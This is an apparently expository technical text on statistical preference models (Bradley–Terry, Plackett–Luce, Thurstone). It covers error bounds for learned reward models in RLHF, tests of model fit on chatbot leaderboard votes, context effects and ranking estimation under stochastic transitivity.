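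The full likelihood has a modest advantage over splitting when rankings are short. If all items have equal utility, splitting raises the variance by 4% for rankings of three items, 6% for four and 14% for nine. In the running example, the total squared error with n rankings is about 4.98/n for the full likelihood and 5.24/n for split rankings.

Wrong standard errors are a bigger danger, because the three pairs in a ranking are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. In the running example, treating the pairs as independent gives an estimated total variance of 4.15/n, about a fifth too low. The usual remedy is to compute the variance of the gradient from whole rankings instead of single pairs.

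Splitting is also more robust in one respect, because it needs only the pairwise probabilities to be right. For example, reversed Gumbel noise still gives logistic pairwise probabilities, so split rankings recover the gaps of 1 between neighbours in the running example. Estimates from the full Plackett–Luce likelihood converge to a gap of 1.00 between A and B but only 0.90 between B and C, and more rankings do not correct this. With short rankings and plenty of data, this protection seems worth a few percent of efficiency.

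### Utilities computed from features

So far, every item has had its own free utility. That is impractical when the items are answers written by a language model, since almost every comparison involves two answers that nobody has judged before. The usual solution is to compute the utility from q known features of the item:

w_a = θᵀφ_a,

where φ_a is the list of feature values for item a and θ holds the coefficients to be estimated. For a flat, the features might be rent, size and distance from the station. For a reward model, they can be the numbers that a language model computes just before its output layer.

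Let x_i be the difference between the features of the two items in comparison i. The utility gap is θᵀx_i/σ, which is linear in θ, so a log-concave F still makes the loss convex. Repeating the argument for the pairwise Hessian gives

Hessian in θ ⪰ (γ/σ²) S, where S = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

The matrix S, usually called the covariance of the feature differences, replaces the Laplacian L. If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, then x_i contains a 1, a −1 and zeros, and S equals L.

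Features can make utility estimates much more precise if they are the right ones. Suppose a single feature takes the values 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, and its true coefficient is 1. With 100 comparisons of each pair under Bradley–Terry, the total squared error in the utilities is about 0.025, compared with 0.042 when each item has a free utility. Features also connect items that no chain of comparisons links. If judges consistently prefer cheaper flats in one city, the model predicts the same preference in another, even if nobody has compared flats across the two.

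The price is a stronger assumption, namely that utility really is a linear function of these features.

Whether the data identify the utilities now depends on the vectors x_i rather than on whether the comparison graph is connected. If vᵀx_i = 0 in every comparison for some nonzero v, adding any multiple of v to θ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so no amount of such data can determine θ in that direction. For example, if judges only compare flats in the same street, the data contain no information about the value of the street.

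Latham and Moharrami (2026) note in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that when people compare a language model's answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt does not change their choices. Shift-invariance therefore leaves one constant per prompt undetermined, unless the features link the prompts.

This matters in their problem, which is to maximize one group's reward while guaranteeing another group a minimum average reward. One cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the second group's average reward meets an absolute minimum. Latham and Moharrami point out that one can instead require a minimum improvement over an existing model, because the constants then cancel.

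Identifying θ is different from estimating it well. Even if every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the data, S can have very small eigenvalues, and the guarantees are weak along the corresponding eigenvectors.

### An error bound for learned rewards

Zhu and colleagues extended the pairwise error bound to linear features under Bradley–Terry. Suppose σ = 1, utilities lie between −B and B, and S is invertible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the MLE satisfies

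(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ S (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C (q + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n),

where θ* holds the true coefficients, C is a numerical constant, and

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

This is the same Bradley–Terry γ as before. The printed lemma has B in place of 2B, which would give γ = 0.197 instead of 0.105 when B = 1. Its proof uses 2B, as do Latham and Moharrami when they restate the result.

The left-hand side is the same average squared error as in the Laplacian semi-norm. The bound grows with the number of features instead of the number of items, so having a million different answers does not by itself loosen it. The bound also avoids the constant ζ from the earlier bound, because the slope of a Bradley–Terry penalty is at most 1 in absolute value.

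If S is not invertible, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to it. The bound on the squared error then has an extra term proportional to λ, which is as small as the rest of the bound if λ is chosen proportional to 1/n.

### Why a small average error can produce a bad policy

Developers use a learned reward to choose a policy, a rule that determines which answer to give. The policy seeks out answers with a high estimated reward, and these may be answers about which the data say little. Zhu and colleagues show the danger with four answers and two features, whose true coefficients are −1 and 0.1:

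| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Judges compare answers 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and answers 2 and 3 in the remaining one. Answers 1 and 2 differ only in feature 2, so the data determine that feature's coefficient well. Only the comparison of answers 2 and 3 gives information about the coefficient of feature 1.

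Answer 2 is much worse than answer 3 but still wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the MLE gives feature 1 the largest positive coefficient the range bound allows. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward then picks answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 unit of utility compared with answer 4. Increasing n doesn't help, because the extra comparisons all involve answers 1 and 2.

This failure barely affects the average squared error. With 1,000 comparisons, the estimated coefficient of feature 1 is about 2.4 too high in the bad case, but only one comparison depends on that coefficient, so the mistake adds less than 0.006 to the average.

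Zhu and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic policy, which maximizes the lowest expected reward under any θ within the error bound around the MLE. In the example, this heavily penalizes answers 1 and 2, because their rewards depend on the poorly measured coefficient. The pessimistic policy's loss then shrinks like 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues confirmed both results in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, in which the MLE's average error fell while the policy based on it remained bad.

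A pessimistic policy will not choose the best answer if the data barely cover that answer's features, and the guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy well. The alternative is to collect comparisons where the estimates are weakest. Zhu and colleagues suggest requesting a comparison of the pair whose difference in features the existing data cover worst.

For large neural networks, computing the worst case over all plausible rewards is usually impractical. InstructGPT's training instead penalized the policy for moving too far from the original model, which keeps its answers similar to those in the data. Zhu and colleagues regard their theorem as a justification for such penalties.

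### When only a few features matter

The error bound grows in proportion to q, so it is weak when there are thousands of features. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies the case where only k of the q coefficients are nonzero. Someone choosing a phone, for example, may care about the price and the camera but not about where it was made.

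If F is strongly log-concave, the best achievable average squared error falls from order q/n to order

k log(q/k) / n.

With 2,048 features, of which 100 matter, k log(q/k) is about 302. Ignoring constant factors, the same accuracy then needs about a seventh as many comparisons. The logarithmic factor arises because we don't know in advance which features matter.

The estimator that reaches this rate fits the model to every possible set of k features and keeps the best fit, which is impossible for large q. A practical alternative is to minimize

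ℓ(θ) + β(|θ_1| + … + |θ_q|).

The added penalty sets many coefficients exactly to zero and keeps the problem convex. Yao and colleagues show that β should shrink like 1/√n. The average squared error is then at most of order √(k log q / n) in general, and of order k log q / n if S has enough curvature in every nearly sparse direction. This condition fails when two features nearly always differ together, because one cannot then tell from the data which of them matters.

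Yao and colleagues also tested the penalty on reward models trained on public datasets of human preferences. They first froze Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and trained only a final layer with 2,048 coefficients. The penalty improved accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3%. When they trained all the weights of Llama and of a smaller model, penalizing only the last layer, accuracy improved by 0.9% for both.

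The first of these experiments matches the theory, which assumes fixed features. It is stronger evidence for the penalty than for sparsity, because shrinking 2,048 coefficients can help even if all of them matter a little. On one dataset, the share of nonzero coefficients rose from about 4.5% with 800 comparisons to 7.5% with 3,200, so the fitted models did not all use the same small set of features. Sparsity is also easier to justify for features such as price than for a language model's internal numbers, because a different choice of coordinates could spread the same preference over all of those numbers.

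### Why neural networks break convexity

Training a reward model often updates the whole network, so the features change along with the coefficients. The loss is still convex in the utilities, but the utilities are no longer linear in the parameters.

Let t be the utility gap in one comparison, now a nonlinear function of the network's weights, and let h = −log F. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the penalty with respect to the weights is

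h″(t) ∇t ∇tᵀ + h′(t) ∇²t.

Log-concavity makes the first term at least zero in every direction. The second term depends on how the network curves, and the choice model does not control its sign. For linear features, ∇²t is zero, so the second term disappears.

Two weights are enough to make the loss non-convex. Suppose the gap between A and B is t = uv, where u and v are weights, and A beats B 73.1% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the best fit is uv = 1. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) achieve it, with an average loss of 0.582. At their midpoint, (0, 0), the loss is 0.693. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at (0, 0) is zero despite the poor fit, so an algorithm that follows the gradient never moves if it starts exactly there.

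The weights are not identifiable either. Doubling u and halving v doesn't change any utility, so the best-fitting weights form curves. This doesn't matter if only the utilities are of interest.

Strong log-concavity can still be used to bound a network's error. Suppose the model is correct, σ = 1 and all gaps stay within the permitted range. If the network's expected loss exceeds the minimum by ε, its average squared error in the utility gap is at most 2ε/γ, however its weights produce the utilities. With γ = 0.105 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.019. It applies to comparisons like those in the training data, and it does not guarantee that training will find a network with such a low loss.

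Zhu and colleagues bounded the error in the weights for smooth nonlinear rewards. The bound contains a term proportional to the network's curvature that does not vanish as n grows, and they left open how to remove it. They showed that the true weights minimize the expected loss, but other weights may also minimize it.

Latham and Moharrami likewise warn that the bound for linear features does not automatically apply to reward models whose features and coefficients are trained together. Freezing the network and fitting only a last layer makes the problem convex again, but the bound then requires the true reward to be a linear function of the frozen features. Otherwise, some error can remain no matter how many comparisons people make.

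## Testing the assumptions and estimating without them

If no utilities reproduce the true choice probabilities, the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) still converges as comparisons accumulate. Its limit depends on which pairs judges compare as well as on what they prefer, and comparing different pairs can change the ranking.

### What the estimate means when the model is wrong

Suppose a beats b with true probability p and the model gives this event probability q. The expected penalty splits into two parts:

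−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the expected penalty of a model that has the probability exactly right. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only when q = p. The utilities affect only D, so with unlimited data the MLE minimizes

Σ s_ab D(p_ab ‖ F(t_ab)),

where s_ab is the share of comparisons that pit a against b. The estimate is therefore the member of the family closest to the true probabilities, and the pairs that judges compare most often count most. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for Bradley–Terry scores learned from language-model data, where s_ab is how often two answers to the same prompt appear together.

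The divergence is asymmetric. D is 0.148 if upsets happen 5% of the time and the model predicts 0.1%, but 0.046 if they happen 0.1% of the time and the model predicts 5%. A misspecified fit therefore avoids near-certain predictions, which is why a few random answers shrink large gaps so much.

A wrong model can also give precise estimates. Makur and Singh prove that, under the conditions that guarantee a unique best fit, the MLE approaches the best-fitting utilities at the same rate, up to constants, whether or not the model is correct. Small standard errors are therefore not evidence that the model fits.

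### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

Consider a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No ranking is right here, but Bradley–Terry always returns one, or a tie. With σ = 1 and unlimited data, the fitted utilities are:

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
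| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |

Whoever chooses which pairs to compare can make the model rank any of the three items first. When 80% of comparisons are between A and B, the model gives A a 66% chance of beating B, close to the true 70%. It gets the other two pairs badly wrong, giving B only a 42% chance against C and C the same chance against A. These errors have little effect on the overall fit because judges rarely compare those pairs.

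Rankings can also go wrong without any cycle. Suppose item 1 beats item 2 in 60% of comparisons, and item 3 beats item 4 in 60%. Items 1 and 2 each beat item 3 in 70% of comparisons and item 4 in 95%. These probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and item 1 is clearly the best. If judges compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks item 1 first.

Now suppose judges compare only 1 with 3, 3 with 4, and 2 with 4. The log-odds put item 1 above item 4 by 0.847 + 0.405 = 1.25, and item 2 above item 4 by 2.94, so Bradley–Terry ranks item 2 first by a wide margin. It also fits all three observed probabilities exactly, so no test on these data could reveal the mistake. The model can't be tested on any comparison graph without loops, because each new pair adds one probability and one free utility gap that can be set to match it.

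The shares stop mattering if the model is exactly right and the graph is connected. Pukdee and colleagues give a condition for this in terms of how a dataset arises. Bradley–Terry can represent the preferences exactly when there is a positive function h such that

(how often a beats b) / (how often b beats a) = h(a)/h(b)

for every compared pair. The function h plays the role of Bradley and Terry's strengths. The condition holds automatically if the winner and the loser of each recorded comparison are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ for winners and p₋ for losers. The score of an item is then

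log(p₊/p₋).

For example, if we draw winners with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for A, B and C, draw losers uniformly, and discard draws in which both are the same item, then A wins 73.1% of the pairs that contain A and B. Their scores differ by exactly 1, as in the running example.

Conversely, if Bradley–Terry represents the preferences, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same preferences, though the real data may have arisen differently.

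Developers can guarantee that comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model well by taking preferred answers from one generator and rejected answers from another. Even a perfect fit does not show that the score measures quality, because the score then measures how much more likely the first generator is than the second to produce an answer. If 30% of the first generator's answers contain a bulleted list and 10% of the second's do, a list alone adds log 3 ≈ 1.10 to an answer's score, even if no reader prefers lists.

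### Testing a model with a known F

Makur and Singh developed a test of whether comparisons could come from a generalized Thurstone model with a given F. From here on, as in their paper, n is the number of items and k is the number of comparisons per pair. The null hypothesis is that some utilities within a bounded range reproduce the probabilities of all compared pairs. Under the alternative, the Frobenius distance (the square root of the summed squared errors) between the true probabilities and those produced by any such utilities is at least nε. When judges compare every pair, this means a typical error per pair of at least roughly ε.

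The test has three steps:

1. Split the comparisons of each pair into two halves.
2. Fit the utilities by maximum likelihood on one half, which gives a fitted probability F̂ for each pair.
3. On the other half, estimate the squared distance between the true and fitted probabilities, and reject the model if it is too large.

The obvious estimate of the squared distance for a pair is (Z/m − F̂)², where Z is the number of wins in the m comparisons held back. On average this is too large by p(1 − p)/m, because the observed win rate fluctuates even when the model is perfect. Makur and Singh instead add up

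Z(Z − 1)/(m(m − 1)) + F̂² − 2F̂Z/m.

The average of Z(Z − 1) is m(m − 1)p², so this expression averages exactly (p − F̂)² for a given fit. The calculation requires F̂ to be independent of Z, which is why the data are split. A single term can be negative. If A wins 7 of 10 comparisons with B and the fitted probability is 0.731, the term is −0.022.

The total, T, must exceed a threshold proportional to n/k. Even if the model is right, T is not zero, for two reasons. Errors in the fitted utilities contribute an amount of order n/k. When judges compare every pair, there are also about n² terms with random errors of order 1/k, and these partly cancel to leave another n/k. A real misfit of ε adds n²ε² to T, so it stands out once n²ε² exceeds n/k, which means once ε exceeds a multiple of

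1/√(nk).

Makur and Singh prove that no test can detect misfits of a smaller order on complete graphs, assuming an odd number of items for technical reasons. Ignoring constants, the threshold is about 0.02 for 21 items with 100 comparisons per pair. The win rate of a single pair has a standard error of up to 0.05, so the test can detect a misfit too small to see in one pair by combining the evidence from all 210 pairs.

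Sparse graphs offer less of this advantage. If judges compare the items only around a single cycle, the same guarantee amounts to a misfit of about 1/√k per compared pair, which is no better than testing one pair at a time. Makur and Singh's lower bounds for cycles and grids are smaller than their upper bounds, so a better test might exist for these designs. Their guarantee does not require a connected graph, so one can test whether a model fits within each connected piece even though the data cannot place the pieces relative to one another.

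The theory does not specify the constant in the threshold, so Makur and Singh generate 400 sets of random utilities, simulate comparisons from the model for each, and use the 95th percentile of the resulting values of T as the threshold. They also prove error bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so an analyst can check the statistic after each new round of comparisons without raising the rate of false alarms.

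### The chatbot leaderboard

Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from the LMSYS leaderboard, a ranking of language models. The groups they tested ranged from the 5 models with the most data to the top 21. For each group, they split the votes at random many times and computed T for each split. With small groups, about 10% of the statistics exceeded the threshold. With 21 models, about 60% did, and the result was similar for Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. They suggest that groups of about nine models can be placed accurately on one scale.

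This is good evidence of misfit in the large group, since the threshold is meant to give a 5% rejection rate when the model is correct. But all the splits reuse the same votes, so 60% does not mean that the test would reject the model on six in ten independent datasets. The rise from 10% to 60% may partly reflect worse fit in larger groups, but with equally many votes per pair, going from 5 to 21 items also halves the smallest misfit that the test can detect.

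The rejection does not show which assumption failed. The test takes F as given, so a wrong F leads to rejection even if choice depends only on utility differences. Cycles, similar answers that are easier to compare, and voters with different noise scales can also cause rejection. A preference for whichever answer comes first can too, because Makur and Singh kept the order of the answers in the data while the model ignores it. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone both failed the test, so switching from one to the other would not help.

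The guarantees also assume that F is strongly log-concave, so they do not cover a Cauchy choice function or the random-answer model, which an analyst might want to try next. Passing the test is weak support for a particular F, because Bradley–Terry and Thurstone are so similar at moderate gaps that both can pass.

### When the other options matter

With more than two options, one can also test independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a consequence of Luce's choice axiom. Under IIA, the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. Fang and colleagues mention the best-known difficulty, the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and the red bus half the time. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, IIA requires all three probabilities to be one third. The commuter seems more likely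 to keep taking the car half the time and split the other half between the buses.

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, proposed a model that allows this. Each ordered pair of items has a number u_xz, the effect of z's presence on the appeal of x. The probability of choosing x from a set C is proportional to

exp(Σ u_xz), summed over the other items z in C.

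In the bus example, suppose u is −log 2 between the two buses and 0 for all other pairs. Every pairwise choice is then an even split, but a commuter choosing among all three options picks the car with probability 1/2 and each bus with probability 1/4.

The model no longer has a single utility per item, but much of the theory still applies. Adding the same constant to every u_xz leaves all probabilities unchanged, and the negative log-likelihood is still convex. Seshadri and colleagues extended the error bound of Shah and colleagues to this model. When the data identify the model, the expected squared error is at most proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of observed choices.

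The model has n(n − 1) − 1 parameters instead of n − 1. For six items that is 29 instead of 5, though an unrestricted model with separate probabilities for every possible set would need 129. The parameters u_xz are also harder to identify, because choices from sets of a single size never determine them, however many choices are observed. Choices from all sets of two different sizes are enough, as long as at least one of those sizes is neither 2 nor n.

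Suppose people choose a, b and c from the full set with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under IIA, a must beat b in 8/9 of direct comparisons. In the context-dependent model, the same data are compatible with any probability that a beats b.

Plackett–Luce is a special case of this model, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare the two. The test statistic is twice the difference between their maximized log-likelihoods. If IIA holds, the statistic for n items follows a chi-squared distribution with n(n − 2) degrees of freedom in large samples, which is 24 degrees of freedom for six items.

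Seshadri and colleagues checked the test on 1,000 simulated datasets with six items. At the 5% level, it rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time when IIA was true, and almost always when it was false, even in fairly small samples. A test against the unrestricted model rejected IIA far too often when it was true, unless the sample was large, because that model has many more parameters to estimate.

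They then used two surveys of travel in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 5,029 choices of how to get to work and 3,157 of how to get to a shopping centre. The test rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. On the held-out fifth of the data, versions of the context-dependent model with fewer parameters also predicted better than Plackett–Luce.

These surveys are harder to interpret because they pool many people. A mixture of commuters with different tastes generally violates IIA even if every commuter satisfies it. Seshadri and colleagues also fitted mixtures of several Plackett–Luce models, but the context-dependent model predicted better, so a small number of taste groups does not seem to explain the whole effect. However, people who have a car available may differ in many ways from people who do not. The set of options then carries information about the chooser, which would appear in the model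 as the influence of one option on another.

### Learning F together with the utilities

If the main concern is that F is wrong, one can keep the difference form and estimate F from the data. The algorithm in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) first fits the utilities with F set to the logistic function. It then holds the utilities fixed and finds the increasing, symmetric F that best fits the observed win rates. It repeats these two steps, using the latest F each time it refits the utilities.

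The step that fits F is isotonic regression. The algorithm sorts the pairs by their estimated utility gap. Wherever the win rate falls as the gap rises, it replaces the two rates with their average, and it repeats this until the rates no longer fall. For example, with gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 and win rates of 0.55, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, it replaces the middle two rates with 0.65. Straight lines between the points complete the function. This step is a convex problem, and the algorithm solves it exactly.

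The learned F is generally not log-concave, so from the second round on, the loss can have several minima as a function of the utilities. Yamasaki therefore fits the utilities with a gradient method that never increases the training error but may not reach the best fit. The learned F can also assign a probability of exactly 0 to an outcome that later occurs, which makes the log-likelihood infinite, so Yamasaki uses the squared error in win probabilities instead.

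When F is unknown, the data determine less about the utilities. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. One can infer only that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, B can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, because for each such value some increasing F fits the data. A known F would fix B's position. More items narrow the range, because they allow more gaps to be compared, but the unit of utility remains arbitrary.

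A flat stretch in the learned F can also make two items tie even though their estimated utilities differ. Yamasaki therefore ranks items by their average predicted win probability against all the others (the Borda count) instead of by utility.

The clearest gains were in men's professional tennis, with 457 players and 2,944 matches from 2025. Yamasaki trained both models on a share of the pairs that had met and predicted the remaining pairs, choosing the number of rounds by cross-validation because too many rounds overfit. The table gives the average squared error over 1,000 random splits:

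| Share of pairs used for training | Bradley–Terry | Isotonic Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| 30% | 0.402 | 0.340 |
| 50% | 0.299 | 0.281 |
| 70% | 0.267 | 0.263 |
| 90% | 0.254 | 0.253 |

For English football and American baseball, the isotonic model had a clearly lower error than Bradley–Terry only when it trained on 10% of the pairs. With 70% or more, its error was very slightly higher. Its rankings agreed a little better with the held-out results in all three sports. With 90% of the pairs for training, Kendall's tau was 0.193 for the isotonic model and 0.189 for Bradley–Terry in tennis, 0.153 and 0.144 in baseball, and 0.424 and 0.410 in football.

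The tennis result is less impressive than it looks. Predicting a 50% chance for every match gives a squared error of at most 0.25, and both models did worse than that at every training share. Most players had too few matches to estimate an unconstrained utility well, and Bradley–Terry produced extreme predictions. The isotonic step makes these less extreme, as a tighter range bound or a penalty on large utilities would. Yamasaki's simulations support this reading. When data were scarce, learning F reduced the error even if the true F was logistic. With plenty of data, it helped only when the true F was a Cauchy function instead. A fair test on the tennis data would compare the isotonic model with a penalized Bradley–Terry model.

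The same trade-off appears when utilities depend on measured features. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, leave the noise distribution unspecified and fix the unit of utility by setting one feature's coefficient to 1. In simulations with 100 items, their estimator had less bias than the Bradley–Terry MLE when the noise was not logistic. When the noise was logistic, the MLE had less bias in most cases because it assumes the correct distribution.

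### Keeping only stochastic transitivity

One can go further and drop the utilities, assuming only strong stochastic transitivity. The items then have an order, and a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Shah and colleagues cite experiments by Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) that rejected every specific F they tested but usually did not reject strong transitivity. Even this weaker assumption can fail, as it does in the choices between similar rectangles, lotteries and frog calls described earlier.

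Without utilities, the aim is to estimate the n × n matrix of win probabilities. Shah and colleagues consider one comparison of every pair and measure the average squared error per entry. If F is known and strongly log-concave, the MLE achieves an error of order 1/n. Their main result is that this rate barely changes when strong transitivity replaces the assumptions about F and the utilities. The best possible worst-case error then lies between order 1/n and order (log n)²/n.

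An example explains the lower limit. Suppose each item always beats every item more than one place below it, but beats the item immediately below it with some unknown probability between 1/2 and 1. The data contain only one comparison for each of these n − 1 probabilities, so no method can estimate them well. Their errors alone add up to order n, which is order 1/n when averaged over the n² entries.

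The estimate is hard to compute. If the order of the items is known, finding the best-fitting matrix is a convex problem. But the order is unknown, and the estimator that reaches this rate searches over all n! orders, which is about 3.6 million for just ten items. Shah and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can compute this estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of n.

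They also analysed a fast alternative, singular value thresholding. It writes the matrix of results as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. It then subtracts 2.1√n from every singular value and drops the patterns whose values would become negative. For 100 items, the cutoff is 21. Random noise rarely produces a singular value that large, while the average level of the entries produces one of about 50. The method's error is of order 1/√n, and no other cutoff improves this rate. For 100 items, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

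Later work narrowed this gap. *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (2018) describes an estimator by Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright that sorts items by their number of wins and reaches the same 1/√n rate in almost linear time.

*Breaking the $1/\sqrt{n}$ Barrier* (2018) introduced the first fast method with a better guarantee for every strongly transitive matrix. Its error is of order n^(−3/4), up to logarithmic factors, and its running time grows like n^2.5.

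Whether fast methods must be less accurate depends on the exact problem. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) studies a related model in which only the rows are ordered. For example, the rows could be experts who answer many questions, with a better expert doing at least as well on each one. Fast methods reach the best possible rate in this model, apart from logarithmic factors. *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (2025) finds no conflict between speed and accuracy for worst-case ranking in the family it studies, but gives evidence that no fast method can also be optimal on every easier subfamily.

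Shah and colleagues compared singular value thresholding with the Thurstone MLE on simulated data. When the data came from a Thurstone model, the MLE's error fell like 1/n, faster than thresholding's. The MLE also did well on Bradley–Terry data. But when the better item in every pair won 90% of the time, the MLE's error stopped falling as the number of items grew, while thresholding's error kept shrinking.

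That failure concerns only the shape of F. A step function that equals 0.9 for every positive gap fits these data perfectly, so choice still depends only on utility differences, and learning F would be enough here. Bradley–Terry, like Thurstone, fits them poorly. With just three such items, compared equally often, it predicts 84% for neighbours and 96% for the best against the worst, instead of 90% for both. In another simulation, Shah and colleagues drew the probabilities at random subject only to strong transitivity, and the error of the Thurstone MLE again did not shrink.

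The drawback of this flexibility is that the result contains no utilities. An analyst learns the order and the win probabilities, but not how much better one item is than another. Without a utility scale, the analyst also has no direct way to predict results for a new item from its features, as a reward model must. For a pair that nobody has compared, transitivity gives only upper and lower limits on its win probability, based on neighbouring pairs.

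Shah and colleagues proved that weakening transitivity further, to moderate or weak stochastic transitivity, makes the worst-case error of any estimator almost as large as with no assumptions. The moderate utility model therefore needs extra structure to improve worst-case accuracy.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* replaces transitivity with the assumption that the matrix of probabilities is approximately low-rank, so that a few numbers per item describe it well. Rock–Paper–Scissors fits this assumption, since its matrix of win probabilities minus 1/2 has rank 2. The method can predict outcomes for pairs that nobody has compared, and it comes with error bounds, but several numbers per item do not by themselves determine a ranking.
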